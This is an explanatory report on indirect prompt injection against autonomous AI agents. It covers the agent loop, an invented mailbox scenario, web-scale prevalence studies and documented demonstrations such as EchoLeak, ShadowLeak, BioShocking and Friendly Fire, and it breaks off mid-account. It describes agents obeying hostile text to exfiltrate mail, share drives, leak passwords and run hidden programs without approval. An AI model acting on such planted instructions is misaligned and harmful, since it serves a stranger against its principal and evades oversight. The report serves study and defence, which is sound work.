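# Adversarial inputs as the ordinary operating environment of autonomous AI agents

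## What does it mean to attack an AI agent through what it reads?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads some content, chooses an action such as sending an email or running a program, sees the result and continues until it has finished a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with a plain language model, which takes one input, returns one output and keeps nothing. An agent carries information from one step to the next, makes plans, and changes things through the tools it can call. It also reads a lot of material that its user didn't write, such as web pages, incoming mail, shared documents, the output of other programs and messages from other agents. Some people write such material to turn the agent against its user. The best-known form of this attack is prompt injection, which security researchers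 have studied since 2022.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and presents the same loop as the core of every agent. Ordinary software around the model first assembles a text, called the prompt, from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, in some tasks hundreds of times, until the model returns a message for the user.

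The model chooses its next action from a single text that contains its instructions, the material the agent has fetched and the results of its earlier actions. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the text grows so long that the software replaces it with a shorter version. A sentence from a web page fetched at the third step is normally still in the prompt at the thirtieth, when the model is choosing what to do with the user's files.

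The text does carry some marks of origin. Codex gives each item of the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with the developer's instructions above the user's. In an account of how it trains models to handle conflicting instructions, OpenAI ranks the output of tools lowest and wants models to ignore malicious instructions there. But the ranking works only as far as the model has learned to follow it, and models do not follow it reliably. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the small units of text that a model processes.

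### An assistant summarises the day's email

In an invented example, Dana runs the office of a small engineering firm and has an assistant that can search her mailbox, open attachments and send messages. She asks it to summarise the day's email. The software places her request below the standing instructions and the list of tools in the prompt. The model uses the mail tool to fetch today's six messages, and the software appends them to the prompt. One confirms a delivery on Tuesday. In another, a colleague named Tom asks for the minutes of last month's meeting. The model writes a short summary that mentions the delivery and Tom's request, and the loop ends.

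Tom's message contained an instruction, and the agent was right not to act on it. Ordinary mail is full of requests, and Dana had asked the agent only to tell her about them. Dana is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word for itself, for the businesses that build products on Claude and for the people who use those products. All six messages, including Tom's, are untrusted content, which means anything the agent reads that its principal did not write or approve. The term describes where a text comes from and implies nothing about the author's honesty.

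The next day, Dana receives a seventh message, from a sender she does not know. The message is polite, but it includes an instruction for the assistant to find the payroll spreadsheet and forward it to an outside address. The loop runs as before until the model has the messages and must choose its next action. It may write the summary and mention that one message contained a strange request, in which case the attack has failed. Or it may search for the spreadsheet, send it, and then write the summary. Dana would still receive a good summary of her day, and nobody would have broken into anything, because the assistant would have used only permissions that Dana gave it.

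The seventh message is hostile content, meaning untrusted content that someone wrote to make an agent act against its principal's wishes. If the assistant forwards the file, the failure is redirection, in which an agent follows a stranger's instruction instead of doing its principal's task. Real products have failed in much this way. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an email application whose assistant was asked to summarise recent mail. The assistant obeyed text in one message and sent the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical mail, to a form the attacker controlled. The company has since fixed the fault. A writer for Android Authority ran nearly the same experiment on a personal mailbox. The writer used an address the assistant did not know to email the mailbox a request for bank details, then told the assistant only to read and summarise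 the newest unread message. The writer received a reply about a minute later.

People who write hostile content need not be criminals. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, describes how the academic Mark Riedl added a line to his profile page, in white text on a white background, asking Microsoft's search engine Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel, and Bing did so. A shop can promote its own product the same way, and a site owner can write text to drive automated visitors away. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes an October 2025 post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, who similarly says that some attackers want only to bias an agent's opinion while it shops, and others want the user's private data.

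Now suppose that the seventh message contains no instruction. It looks like a note from a supplier and falsely states that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. The assistant writes in its summary that the supplier's account has changed. This is deception, a failure in which the agent keeps to its principal's task but acts on false beliefs that a stranger planted. A more careful assistant would have written that a message in the supplier's name claims the account has changed. If Dana had also asked the assistant to pay the outstanding invoices, that caution would have saved her money.

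Redirection and deception can look the same from the outside. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) got Bing's chat assistant to give wrong summaries of search results by placing instructions in text that it read. The user got a false summary, as Dana does, but the assistant was doing the attacker's task instead of the user's.

Many attacks mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email from a 2025 attack that outside researchers reported to the company. The email posed as a follow-up to talks about a restructuring, asked for an employee's details, and falsely claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve and submit them. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. This figure is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that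 make the agent do what the attacker wanted under a stated test procedure. It is hard to interpret without knowing that procedure.

According to OpenAI, early attacks of this kind could be as simple as a command to visiting agents in an edited Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to follow such commands, attackers turned to social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. Attackers can make the same adjustment against a single product within an afternoon. This is called an adaptive attack, one that the attacker revises based on how the agent or its defences responded to earlier attempts. OpenAI argues that filtering out a well-made pretext is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

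### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The name is older than today's agents. On 12 September 2022 Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took up some examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence itself directed the model to ignore the task and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt, even after Goodside had added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison's worry was that developers were building products in exactly this way, by joining their own instructions and somebody else's text into a single string. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command. (A Twitter user had already used the phrase "prompt injection" that May, but Willison's post made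 it current.)

At that stage the attacker was usually the person typing, and the victim was the developer. For example, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, and within days strangers got it to threaten the president. The company suffered little harm beyond embarrassment.

Earlier research had assumed that the user was the one attacking the model. Greshake and colleagues considered attacks by a third party, who can put text where a model is likely to fetch it, on a website or in an email, and so reach other people's assistants without having access to them. They named this indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction its principal did not give, and it is indirect when the text is in content that the agent retrieves. The message about Dana's payroll file is an indirect injection.

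In a jailbreak, the model's own user tries to make it break its rules, for example by coaxing it into explaining how to build a bomb. The user is the attacker and the possible victims are other people, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. Willison (2024) writes that jailbreaks attack the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. By his definition, an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins the two. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints his wording.

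The distinction matters in practice because a model that refuses every forbidden topic may still hand over the payroll file. Forwarding a spreadsheet breaks no rule about dangerous content, and Dana might ask for it tomorrow, in which case the assistant should do it. Whether the action is right depends on who asked. Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the terms tend to think prompt injection only makes chatbots embarrass their makers, and so dismiss it as irrelevant to their own work.

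The two do overlap. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, Bing's assistant ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but complied when such text appeared in content it had retrieved. The researchers also describe users who unknowingly attack themselves by copying a passage that contains a planted instruction from a website and pasting it into ChatGPT.

### From answering to acting

Willison (2023) argues that prompt injection "turns from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" once developers let models call other services, run searches and execute code. He contrasts this with a translation program that is made to talk like a pirate, which harms no one.

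OpenAI explains the change with two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A model that only answers questions already has a sink of a kind, because it can mislead its readers, but a model with a mailbox can also send messages. According to Willison (2025), data theft becomes easy when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Dana's assistant has all three. It needs the first two to summarise her mail, and it can send messages because she sometimes wants it to reply.

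Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant of this type on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It could search, open pages, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes, but its tools returned prepared content and touched no real systems. When an incoming email contained planted text, the assistant sent that text to people in the address book, so it could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved planted text in its notes, and the text influenced it again in a new session when the user asked it to look up the last conversation.

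Researchers used hidden text to give Bing's assistant, a finished product, the goal of learning the user's real name without raising suspicion. The assistant worked towards the name over several turns of small talk, making up its own pretexts, and then offered a link meant to pass the name on. An attacker who redirects a capable agent can therefore use its capabilities without scripting the details.

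In these demonstrations, the researchers chose and described examples that worked, but did not count how often the attacks failed. They acknowledge that their attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs. The results are good evidence that a stranger's text can steer an assistant's tools, but they don't show how a 2026 model would fare.

### The argument in three steps

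If strangers can steer an agent through its reading, it matters how much of the blame for the result belongs to the agent. One line of argument gives a demanding answer:

1. Agents meet hostile content routinely, in the course of ordinary work.
2. Therefore "an attacker made it do that" does not excuse an agent's failure.
3. Therefore manipulation resistance is part of goal reliability.

Manipulation resistance here means an agent's tendency to keep serving its principal when content it reads is written to prevent this. Goal reliability means how dependably an agent's actions serve its principal's goals across the inputs it will meet in use. The argument depends on that last phrase, because if those inputs normally include hostile messages, an agent that serves Dana well only on days without them is not serving her reliably.

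OpenAI takes a position close to this report's starting point: "Safe interaction with the adversarial outside world is necessary for fully autonomous agents." It compares an agent to a customer support worker who can grant refunds and hears all day from people with an interest in misleading them. An employer hiring for that job knows that some callers will lie and that dealing with those lies is part of the work.

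The same comparison also supports the opposing view. OpenAI expects that the support worker will sometimes be fooled, and its remedy is to cap refunds and flag suspicious messages to limit the damage from a successful lie. Someone could accept that hostile content is normal and still conclude that the duty falls on whoever decides what the agent can do. In that case, Dana's complaint is with the people who let a mail summariser send files to strangers.

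The argument has other weaknesses. How routine hostile content is depends on what the agent reads, which differs between an agent that browses the open web and one that sees only a firm's own records. The step from excuses to goals is also harder to justify when an agent is deceived than when it is redirected. When Dana's assistant forwarded the payroll file, it departed from her task, which is hard to describe as reliably serving her goals. But it was doing its usual task when it repeated the false bank details. A defender could say that its goals were fully intact and its information was bad, as one would say of an honest clerk deceived by a forged letter.

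## How common is hostile content in what agents read?

The argument begins with the claim that agents meet hostile content in the course of ordinary work. The direct way to check this would be to count the hostile items in everything a large number of agents had read. Most of the available studies take the easier approach of counting hostile items in places where agents might look, such as public web pages, collections of add-on tools and a social network for agents.

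### A search of 1.2 billion web pages

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed of these counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, from research papers and incident reports, then swapped words to generate variants, for a total of 3,963 phrases.

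The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. The researchers grouped matches with the same wording and setting, then checked the groups by hand, along with individual matches where necessary. They accepted a match if the text worked as an instruction to a machine and did not merely quote or discuss one. However, they accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers never display, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

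Fifty-seven percent of the matches were false alarms. The remaining 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in every million and one host in 87,000.

Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the injections to the people who run the site, and 17.6% to people who had placed material on somebody else's platform, such as a job advert. Comments and forum posts made up the other 1.8%. The typical injection is therefore on a site whose owner wants to interfere with visiting agents.

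To study what the injections were meant to do, the researchers added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They found these by searching for injection phrases, so the additions can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The table sorts the combined 15,387 injections by apparent aim. Some have several aims, so the counts add up to more than the total.

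| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the reader | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse it |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
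| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Give a good review, or cite this page above others |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the standing instructions or secret keys |

Attempts at theft are very rare. The 13 injections were on ten pages, and even if all ten came from Common Crawl, they would be one page in 120 million. The most common wording, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class such instructions as offensive, but one of their examples also sets terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Some of the apparent vandalism is therefore probably a defence against scraping, the bulk copying of pages by automated programs.

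Both kinds can be hostile content, since an agent that returns random numbers instead of a summary has failed its user, whatever the site owner's grievance. A plain request not to train on a page is a harder case, because an agent that is only reading the page for its user can comply and still do what the user asked. Counting only promotion, theft and destructive commands leaves at most 1,408 pages, or about 1.2 per million.

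Human visitors would rarely notice these injections. Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the combined set as invisible. Some 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments in the page's code and data meant for search engines. The rest were in the page itself, often in tiny type or the background colour. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections had gone. Of the 2,939 they could still examine, 236 were visible.

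The researchers checked the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

### What models did with the injections

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether this text has any effect by picking 100 distinct injections at random and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the page's code), the server's raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of what a browser would show. The researchers inspected the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

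The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%. Compliance varied with the form of the page, from 3.9% on plain text to 1.1% on both HTML and snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. The researchers explain that the surrounding code lets a model see that an instruction is hidden, and that stripping a page down to its text removes this clue. The study's highest rate, 8%, came from small models (up to 8 billion parameters) reading plain text. Larger open models and closed commercial ones complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text trials.

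Some of the apparent resistance came from models failing to give a usable answer. This happened in 20.3% of trials with HTML and 25.8% with raw responses, because the pages were too long for some models. In six trials, the model warned about the injected instruction but still obeyed it.

Taken at face value, the two rates multiply to about one obeyed injection in every 8 million pages. But they come from a single task, and the models had no tools that could do damage. Most of the injections were crude, and none had been adapted to the models. The rates are therefore a fair estimate for models summarising pages from today's web, but they are a poor guide to how an agent would fare against a determined attacker.

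### From pages to encounters

A rate per page can be turned into a chance per agent. Call the share of hostile pages *p*, so that 1 − *p* is the chance that one page is clean. If an agent reads *n* pages and each is a separate random draw, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one hostile page is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 8 hostile pages per million, an agent that reads 1,000 pages has a 0.8% chance of meeting at least one injection. At 100,000 pages the chance is about 55%, and at a million pages an encounter is almost certain. On the narrower count of 1.2 per million, the chance at 100,000 pages is about 11%.

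This calculation wrongly treats the pages an agent reads as separate random draws. Injected pages cluster on a few hosts, since an operator who adds a line to a site's template or server settings adds it to every page. In the combined data of Khodayari and colleagues, an instruction to tell a story about some topic appears on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. Sixteen hosts carry more than a hundred injections each. Agents also tend to read several pages of a site before leaving it.

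Suppose an agent reads its 100,000 pages by choosing 1,000 hosts at random and reading 100 pages on each. The chance that any of those hosts is among the 285 is about 1%, not 55%. If most pages on an affected host carry the text, the expected number of hostile pages is still roughly one, but nearly every agent would meet none, and an unlucky one would meet dozens in a row.

Exposure also depends on which sites the agent visits. Khodayari and colleagues found that hostile content was less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Rates were elevated for job listings, shopping and web hosting, even on some popular domains, and low for banking and air travel. An agent that applies for jobs will therefore encounter more hostile text than one that checks flight times, so a single value of *p* doesn't describe either agent well.

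Some agents also don't receive all of a page. Of the 12,075 injections, 5,408 were in HTTP headers. Software that passes only a page's text to the model leaves those out, so its users' exposure is lower than 8 per million.

### Google's scan and the security companies' finds

In April 2026 Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold 2 to 3 billion pages. It also began by searching for telltale phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it fitted the surrounding document. People reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were research papers, teaching material and security articles. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on injections with a note telling AI agents to treat the article as educational and ignore the commands it reproduces. The agents'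 principals did not write that instruction, but following it would do them no harm.

Google sorted what remained into pranks, helpful guidance, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, data theft, and destruction. One prank asked agents to change their tone of voice. The helpful guidance included a request that AI summaries add some relevant context. One deterrent lured agents to a second page that sends endless text to waste their time. A few injections tried to steal data, and some others told the agent to delete all files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and saw mostly individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It found few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

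Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The company expects the scale and sophistication of such attacks to grow soon. But Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also a short time for judging a trend. The archive leaves out most social media, which Google said it would cover in a separate study that it does not appear to have published yet.

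Security companies report more alarming material, but they also sell protection against it and tend to publish what they catch without saying how much they searched. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a report by one such company, Forcepoint, published in the same week as Google's. Forcepoint found a page with complete PayPal payment instructions for agents that can spend money, and another that steered agents towards a donation link. It also found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but according to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Reuse is weak evidence of organisation because people copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of all injections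 in their data, and they see no proof of coordination in that.

Unit 42's March 2026 report describes a dozen live cases. They include a betting site that poses as a well-known brand and presents itself to AI readers as the only trusted source, and two sites with hidden instructions to pay $5,000. The most elaborate case is a scam page selling "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contains 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an automated ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed review system.

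The injections Unit 42 detected differ sharply from those found in Common Crawl. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, whereas command-style attacks of every kind were about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl. Plainly visible text is the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, but is rare in the academic study. A security company's monitoring probably favours suspicious sites, and the two groups categorised their cases differently. Unit 42 gives neither its total number of cases nor the number of pages it examined, so its percentages can't be used to calculate how common injections are on the pages it monitors.

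In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers reported on links to AI assistants that they had seen in email traffic over 60 days. Many websites now offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In some of these links, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The researchers counted 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. If the assistant stores this instruction in its memory, the instruction can bias answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

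All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons is marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. Microsoft does not say how many links it examined. It reports that the effect varies between assistants and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The finding still matters for the web counts because a polite request to remember a company contains none of the phrases that usually reveal an injection. The request also reaches the model as if the user had typed it.

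### Tools, skills and a social network for agents

Agents also read the descriptions of their tools. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Others load skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. An attacker who publishes a server or a skill can place an injection in text that the agent must read to use it, a technique known as tool poisoning.

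Ox Security, another vendor, examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged and in 26% of the flagged skills. These are shares of components that Ox already considered suspicious. The 22% would represent about 2% of all servers if Ox flagged one in ten, but about 0.02% if it flagged one in a thousand. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged components, so the overall share cannot be calculated from its report. The percentages can still be used to compare methods. None of the flagged skills ran harmful code on installation, as malicious software traditionally does, while about a quarter used instructions instead.

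Two other scans report flagged items as a share of everything they covered, and their results differ widely. Island, a vendor, reports that about 3.3% of server builds show some sign of embedded instructions or manipulated output. Northecho, a small scanning project and a weaker source, flagged seven of the 1,139 servers it checked for hidden instructions, then read all seven and confirmed none. Two were security tools that contained the suspicious phrases because they search for them, and one was a deliberate test case. Island's broader category explains part of the gap, but its figure also counts signs that may not be attacks. When Khodayari and colleagues checked their own matches in Common Crawl, they threw out more than half.

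According to gentic.news, in January 2026 Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. That rate is far higher than on the open web, though a malicious skill doesn't have to work by injection. A single campaign was responsible for 335 of the malicious skills. Without it, the rate would have been about 0.2%, so an agent's chance of picking a bad skill depended mostly on whether one group of attackers was active that month.

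The rate is similarly high on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 137,014 items there and classified 13,799 of them, or 10%, as containing injections. By the formula above, an agent would have an even chance of meeting one after about seven items, but clustering makes this estimate unreliable here too. Keane found a higher rate in an earlier, smaller sample and traces the difference to a single account. The classification scheme was also devised by a single master's student, so the 10% is less certain than the web figures. Still, it is more than ten thousand times the rate in Common Crawl, and only enormous classification errors could close that gap.

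### What a phrase search cannot find

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task outright, and they conclude that subtle persuasion is not the usual method. That is true of their sample, but they searched for orders to ignore previous instructions, so the result partly reflects the search terms and may not hold for the web as a whole. They call their figures a lower bound for explicit, text-based injections and say they could have missed disguised wording, languages other than English and text inside images. A site can also show one page to an ordinary crawler and another to an AI agent, in which case the archive holds only the harmless version.

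Academic peer review gives some idea of what the search terms miss. Some reviewers use language models to assess papers, so authors who want good reviews have a reason to try to influence the models. An audit in July 2025 found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 preprints (papers posted online before formal review). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reprints the instructions. At least ten are short orders to write a positive review, which a phrase search catches easily.

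*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that a phrase search would not catch. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, leaving the scientific evidence unchanged. Across three reviewer models, this worked in 75.1% of attempts and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten. The rewritten paper contains only ordinary prose, with no hidden sentences or instructions, and nobody could tell from the text alone whether the author was deceiving the reviewer or just writing better. The false note about a supplier's bank account in Dana's mailbox would also pass a phrase search because it, too, is ordinary prose.

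Little is known about how common hostile content is in private email. Common Crawl does not contain private email, and Microsoft's study covered only one type of link in it. Attackers who target a specific victim have good reason to use private channels, and some real attacks on products in use arrived by email. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into what AI agents read, which suggests there is a market for them. Such tools could make hostile content more common than the 2025 web counts indicate, but their existence does not show how often anyone uses them.

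### Is it routine?

On the best available figures, any one agent rarely encounters an injection on the open web. If 10,000 people each had an assistant that opened 100 web pages a day, then at 8 hostile pages per million, each assistant would meet one about every three and a half years on average. The company that makes the assistant would see about eight encounters a day across a million page views. Clustering would make the encounters come in bunches but wouldn't change the average. If the models followed injected instructions as often as they did in the trials, one of them would do so about every eight days, most likely by producing nonsense.

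Hostile content is therefore "routine" for the developer of a widely used agent, though the word would mislead an individual user. The developer can predict that some of its agents will read hostile content this week, but not which ones. Similarly, a supermarket chain can be sure that it will receive some forged banknotes this month, even though any one cashier may go years without being handed one. In this sense, the first step of the argument holds for agents that browse the open web in large numbers.

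The claim that agents ordinarily encounter hostile content is stronger where authors have something to gain from the reader's decision, as with job applications, skill marketplaces or papers under review. These counts don't support the claim for an agent that reads only a firm's internal records, which would need evidence that hostile content gets into those records at all.

The word also suggests danger, which the web data do not bear out. Much of what the scans found is jokes or complaints about scraping, which an agent could meet every day with little harm to anyone. Serious attacks are scarce in the same data, but their base rate is the wrong measure of the risk to a particular person, because attackers choose their targets. The message about the payroll file reached Dana's assistant because someone wanted the file and wrote to her. A person willing to send such a message every morning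 can make hostile content a daily event for her, however rare it is elsewhere.

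## By what routes has hostile content reached agents in use?

Even if hostile content is rare, a person who wants Dana's payroll file needs only one place where they can write and Dana's assistant will read. Agents in use read from at least six kinds of places, which differ in who can write to them and what an agent can do after reading.

| Route | Who can write there | What the agent can typically do next |
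|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, and anyone who can post on someone else's site | Give a wrong answer, or act on sites where the user is logged in |
| Email and calendar entries | In most set-ups, anyone who knows the user's address | Search the mailbox, send messages, open connected accounts |
| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights, or whose file the user accepts | Misjudge the document, copy or change other files |
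| Code repositories and tool descriptions | Contributors to a project, publishers of packages and tools | Run programs with the user's permissions |
| Stored memory | The agent itself, after reading any of the other sources | Repeat the effect in later tasks |
| Messages from other agents | The agents it works with, and whoever has influenced them | Use its own tools, including some that the first agent lacks |

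The entries in the right-hand column are possible because users give agents access. A 2026 report by Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

Public reports of attacks mix three very different kinds of evidence. Nearly all the public cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product themselves to show that it can fail. Others are attempts in the wild, in which somebody publishes or sends hostile content for their own ends, such as the scam page that contained text telling automated ad reviewers to approve it. Often nobody knows whether these attempts worked. The third kind is a confirmed loss, in which a victim has lost data or money to an attack.

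### Web pages

A browser agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, which is often logged in to mail, shopping and work accounts, so a hostile page can affect all of those accounts.

In July 2026 the security firm LayerX disclosed a demonstration named BioShocking. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* describes controlled tests in which one web page led six AI browsers to treat their situation as a game where their usual restrictions did not apply. The six included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. The agents copied the user's login details and sent them to the attacker. The page redirected the agents to the attacker's task by planting a false belief.

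OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller companies did not respond. PointGuard AI, which sells security for AI systems, notes that the attack needed no conventional software vulnerability. That may help explain the uneven response, since the vendors had no single faulty line of code to correct.

Some browser agents have been hijacked without reading anything hostile. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 finding by Manifold Security about Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The extension waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and have Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. The model received what looked like a genuine command from its principal, although news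 coverage grouped the case with prompt injection. Better judgement about strangers' text would not have helped, so the case has no bearing on manipulation resistance.

### Email and calendar entries

Email is the route with the longest public record, and over time email attacks came to require less action from the victim. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, that became known in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found inside a link. The data left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

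EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in the same product in 2025, needed no click from the user. An outsider sent an email to someone at the target company. When Copilot retrieved the email during a task, the planted text led it to fetch other internal data and encode that data in a request that the attacker could observe. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

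*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real-world in the sense that companies were using the product, but it was a researcher's demonstration with no known victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known use against customers.

ShadowLeak, another 2025 demonstration, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email to the user contained instructions, hidden from view, to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. Researchers reported the problem in June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The 2025 email attack with the 50% success rate also targeted a user who asked for deep research on the day's mail. That attack was a demonstration too, so the 50% does not measure how often customers' data was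 stolen.

The attack on Manus, an agent that connects to Gmail and other services, is more unusual because the agent had some protection against injections, which worked at first. TechRadar reported that researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus told its owner that the message was malicious. The wording of the reply led them to think that Manus had started to follow the instruction before a security check interrupted it. They then disguised some code in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently decoded the content only to display it, but the decoding ran the code on the server before Manus warned the owner.

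The code was a harmless test, and Salt Labs says the exploit no longer works. The case is hard to classify because Manus may not have been following instructions in the message. It used a powerful tool to read the message, and reading it with that tool also ran the code. An agent can therefore treat an email as suspicious and still run hostile code while inspecting it.

Strangers can often put text in front of an agent by sending a calendar invitation, just as they can with email. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, Zenity Labs presented PleaseFix, a set of demonstrations in which emails, invitations and web pages redirected browser agents. Notebookcheck describes an attack on Claude in Chrome that needed one prepared email and a request to summarise the inbox. The agent sent out the contents of the mailbox, shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker, and let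 the attacker take over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. It did this even in the mode where it is supposed to ask before acting. The attack on Perplexity's Comet used hostile text in a calendar invitation.

Zenity called these "zero-click" attacks. The victim doesn't have to open the message or follow a link, but must give the agent an ordinary task that leads it to the text, such as Dana's request for her daily summary. Callahan (2026) reports in *PleaseFix* that some vendors declined to issue a fix.

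### Documents, code and tool descriptions

Shared documents are a natural target inside a firm, because an office AI assistant may search files that nobody has opened for months. A single contractor with editing rights could place text where every colleague's assistant might find it. The Zenity demonstration also suggests how an attacker could move from email to documents. If the agent shares a drive with the attacker and grants editing rights, the attacker can add text to the files there.

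The instructions to AI reviewers hidden in 18 preprints are the clearest real-world attempts to use this route. The authors had no access to the reviewers' computers and didn't need it, because the reviewers had agreed to read their submissions. Finding the instructions does not show that any of them changed a verdict.

Code repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project, carry a higher risk because a coding agent can run programs. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. As openmatter describes in *Industry Updates*, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a note to a software library's introductory text file, recommending what looked like a routine security check but actually started a hidden program. When a user asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to review the library and let it work without supervision, the agent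 ran the program on the user's machine without asking for approval. The note worked unchanged on four models from the two companies.

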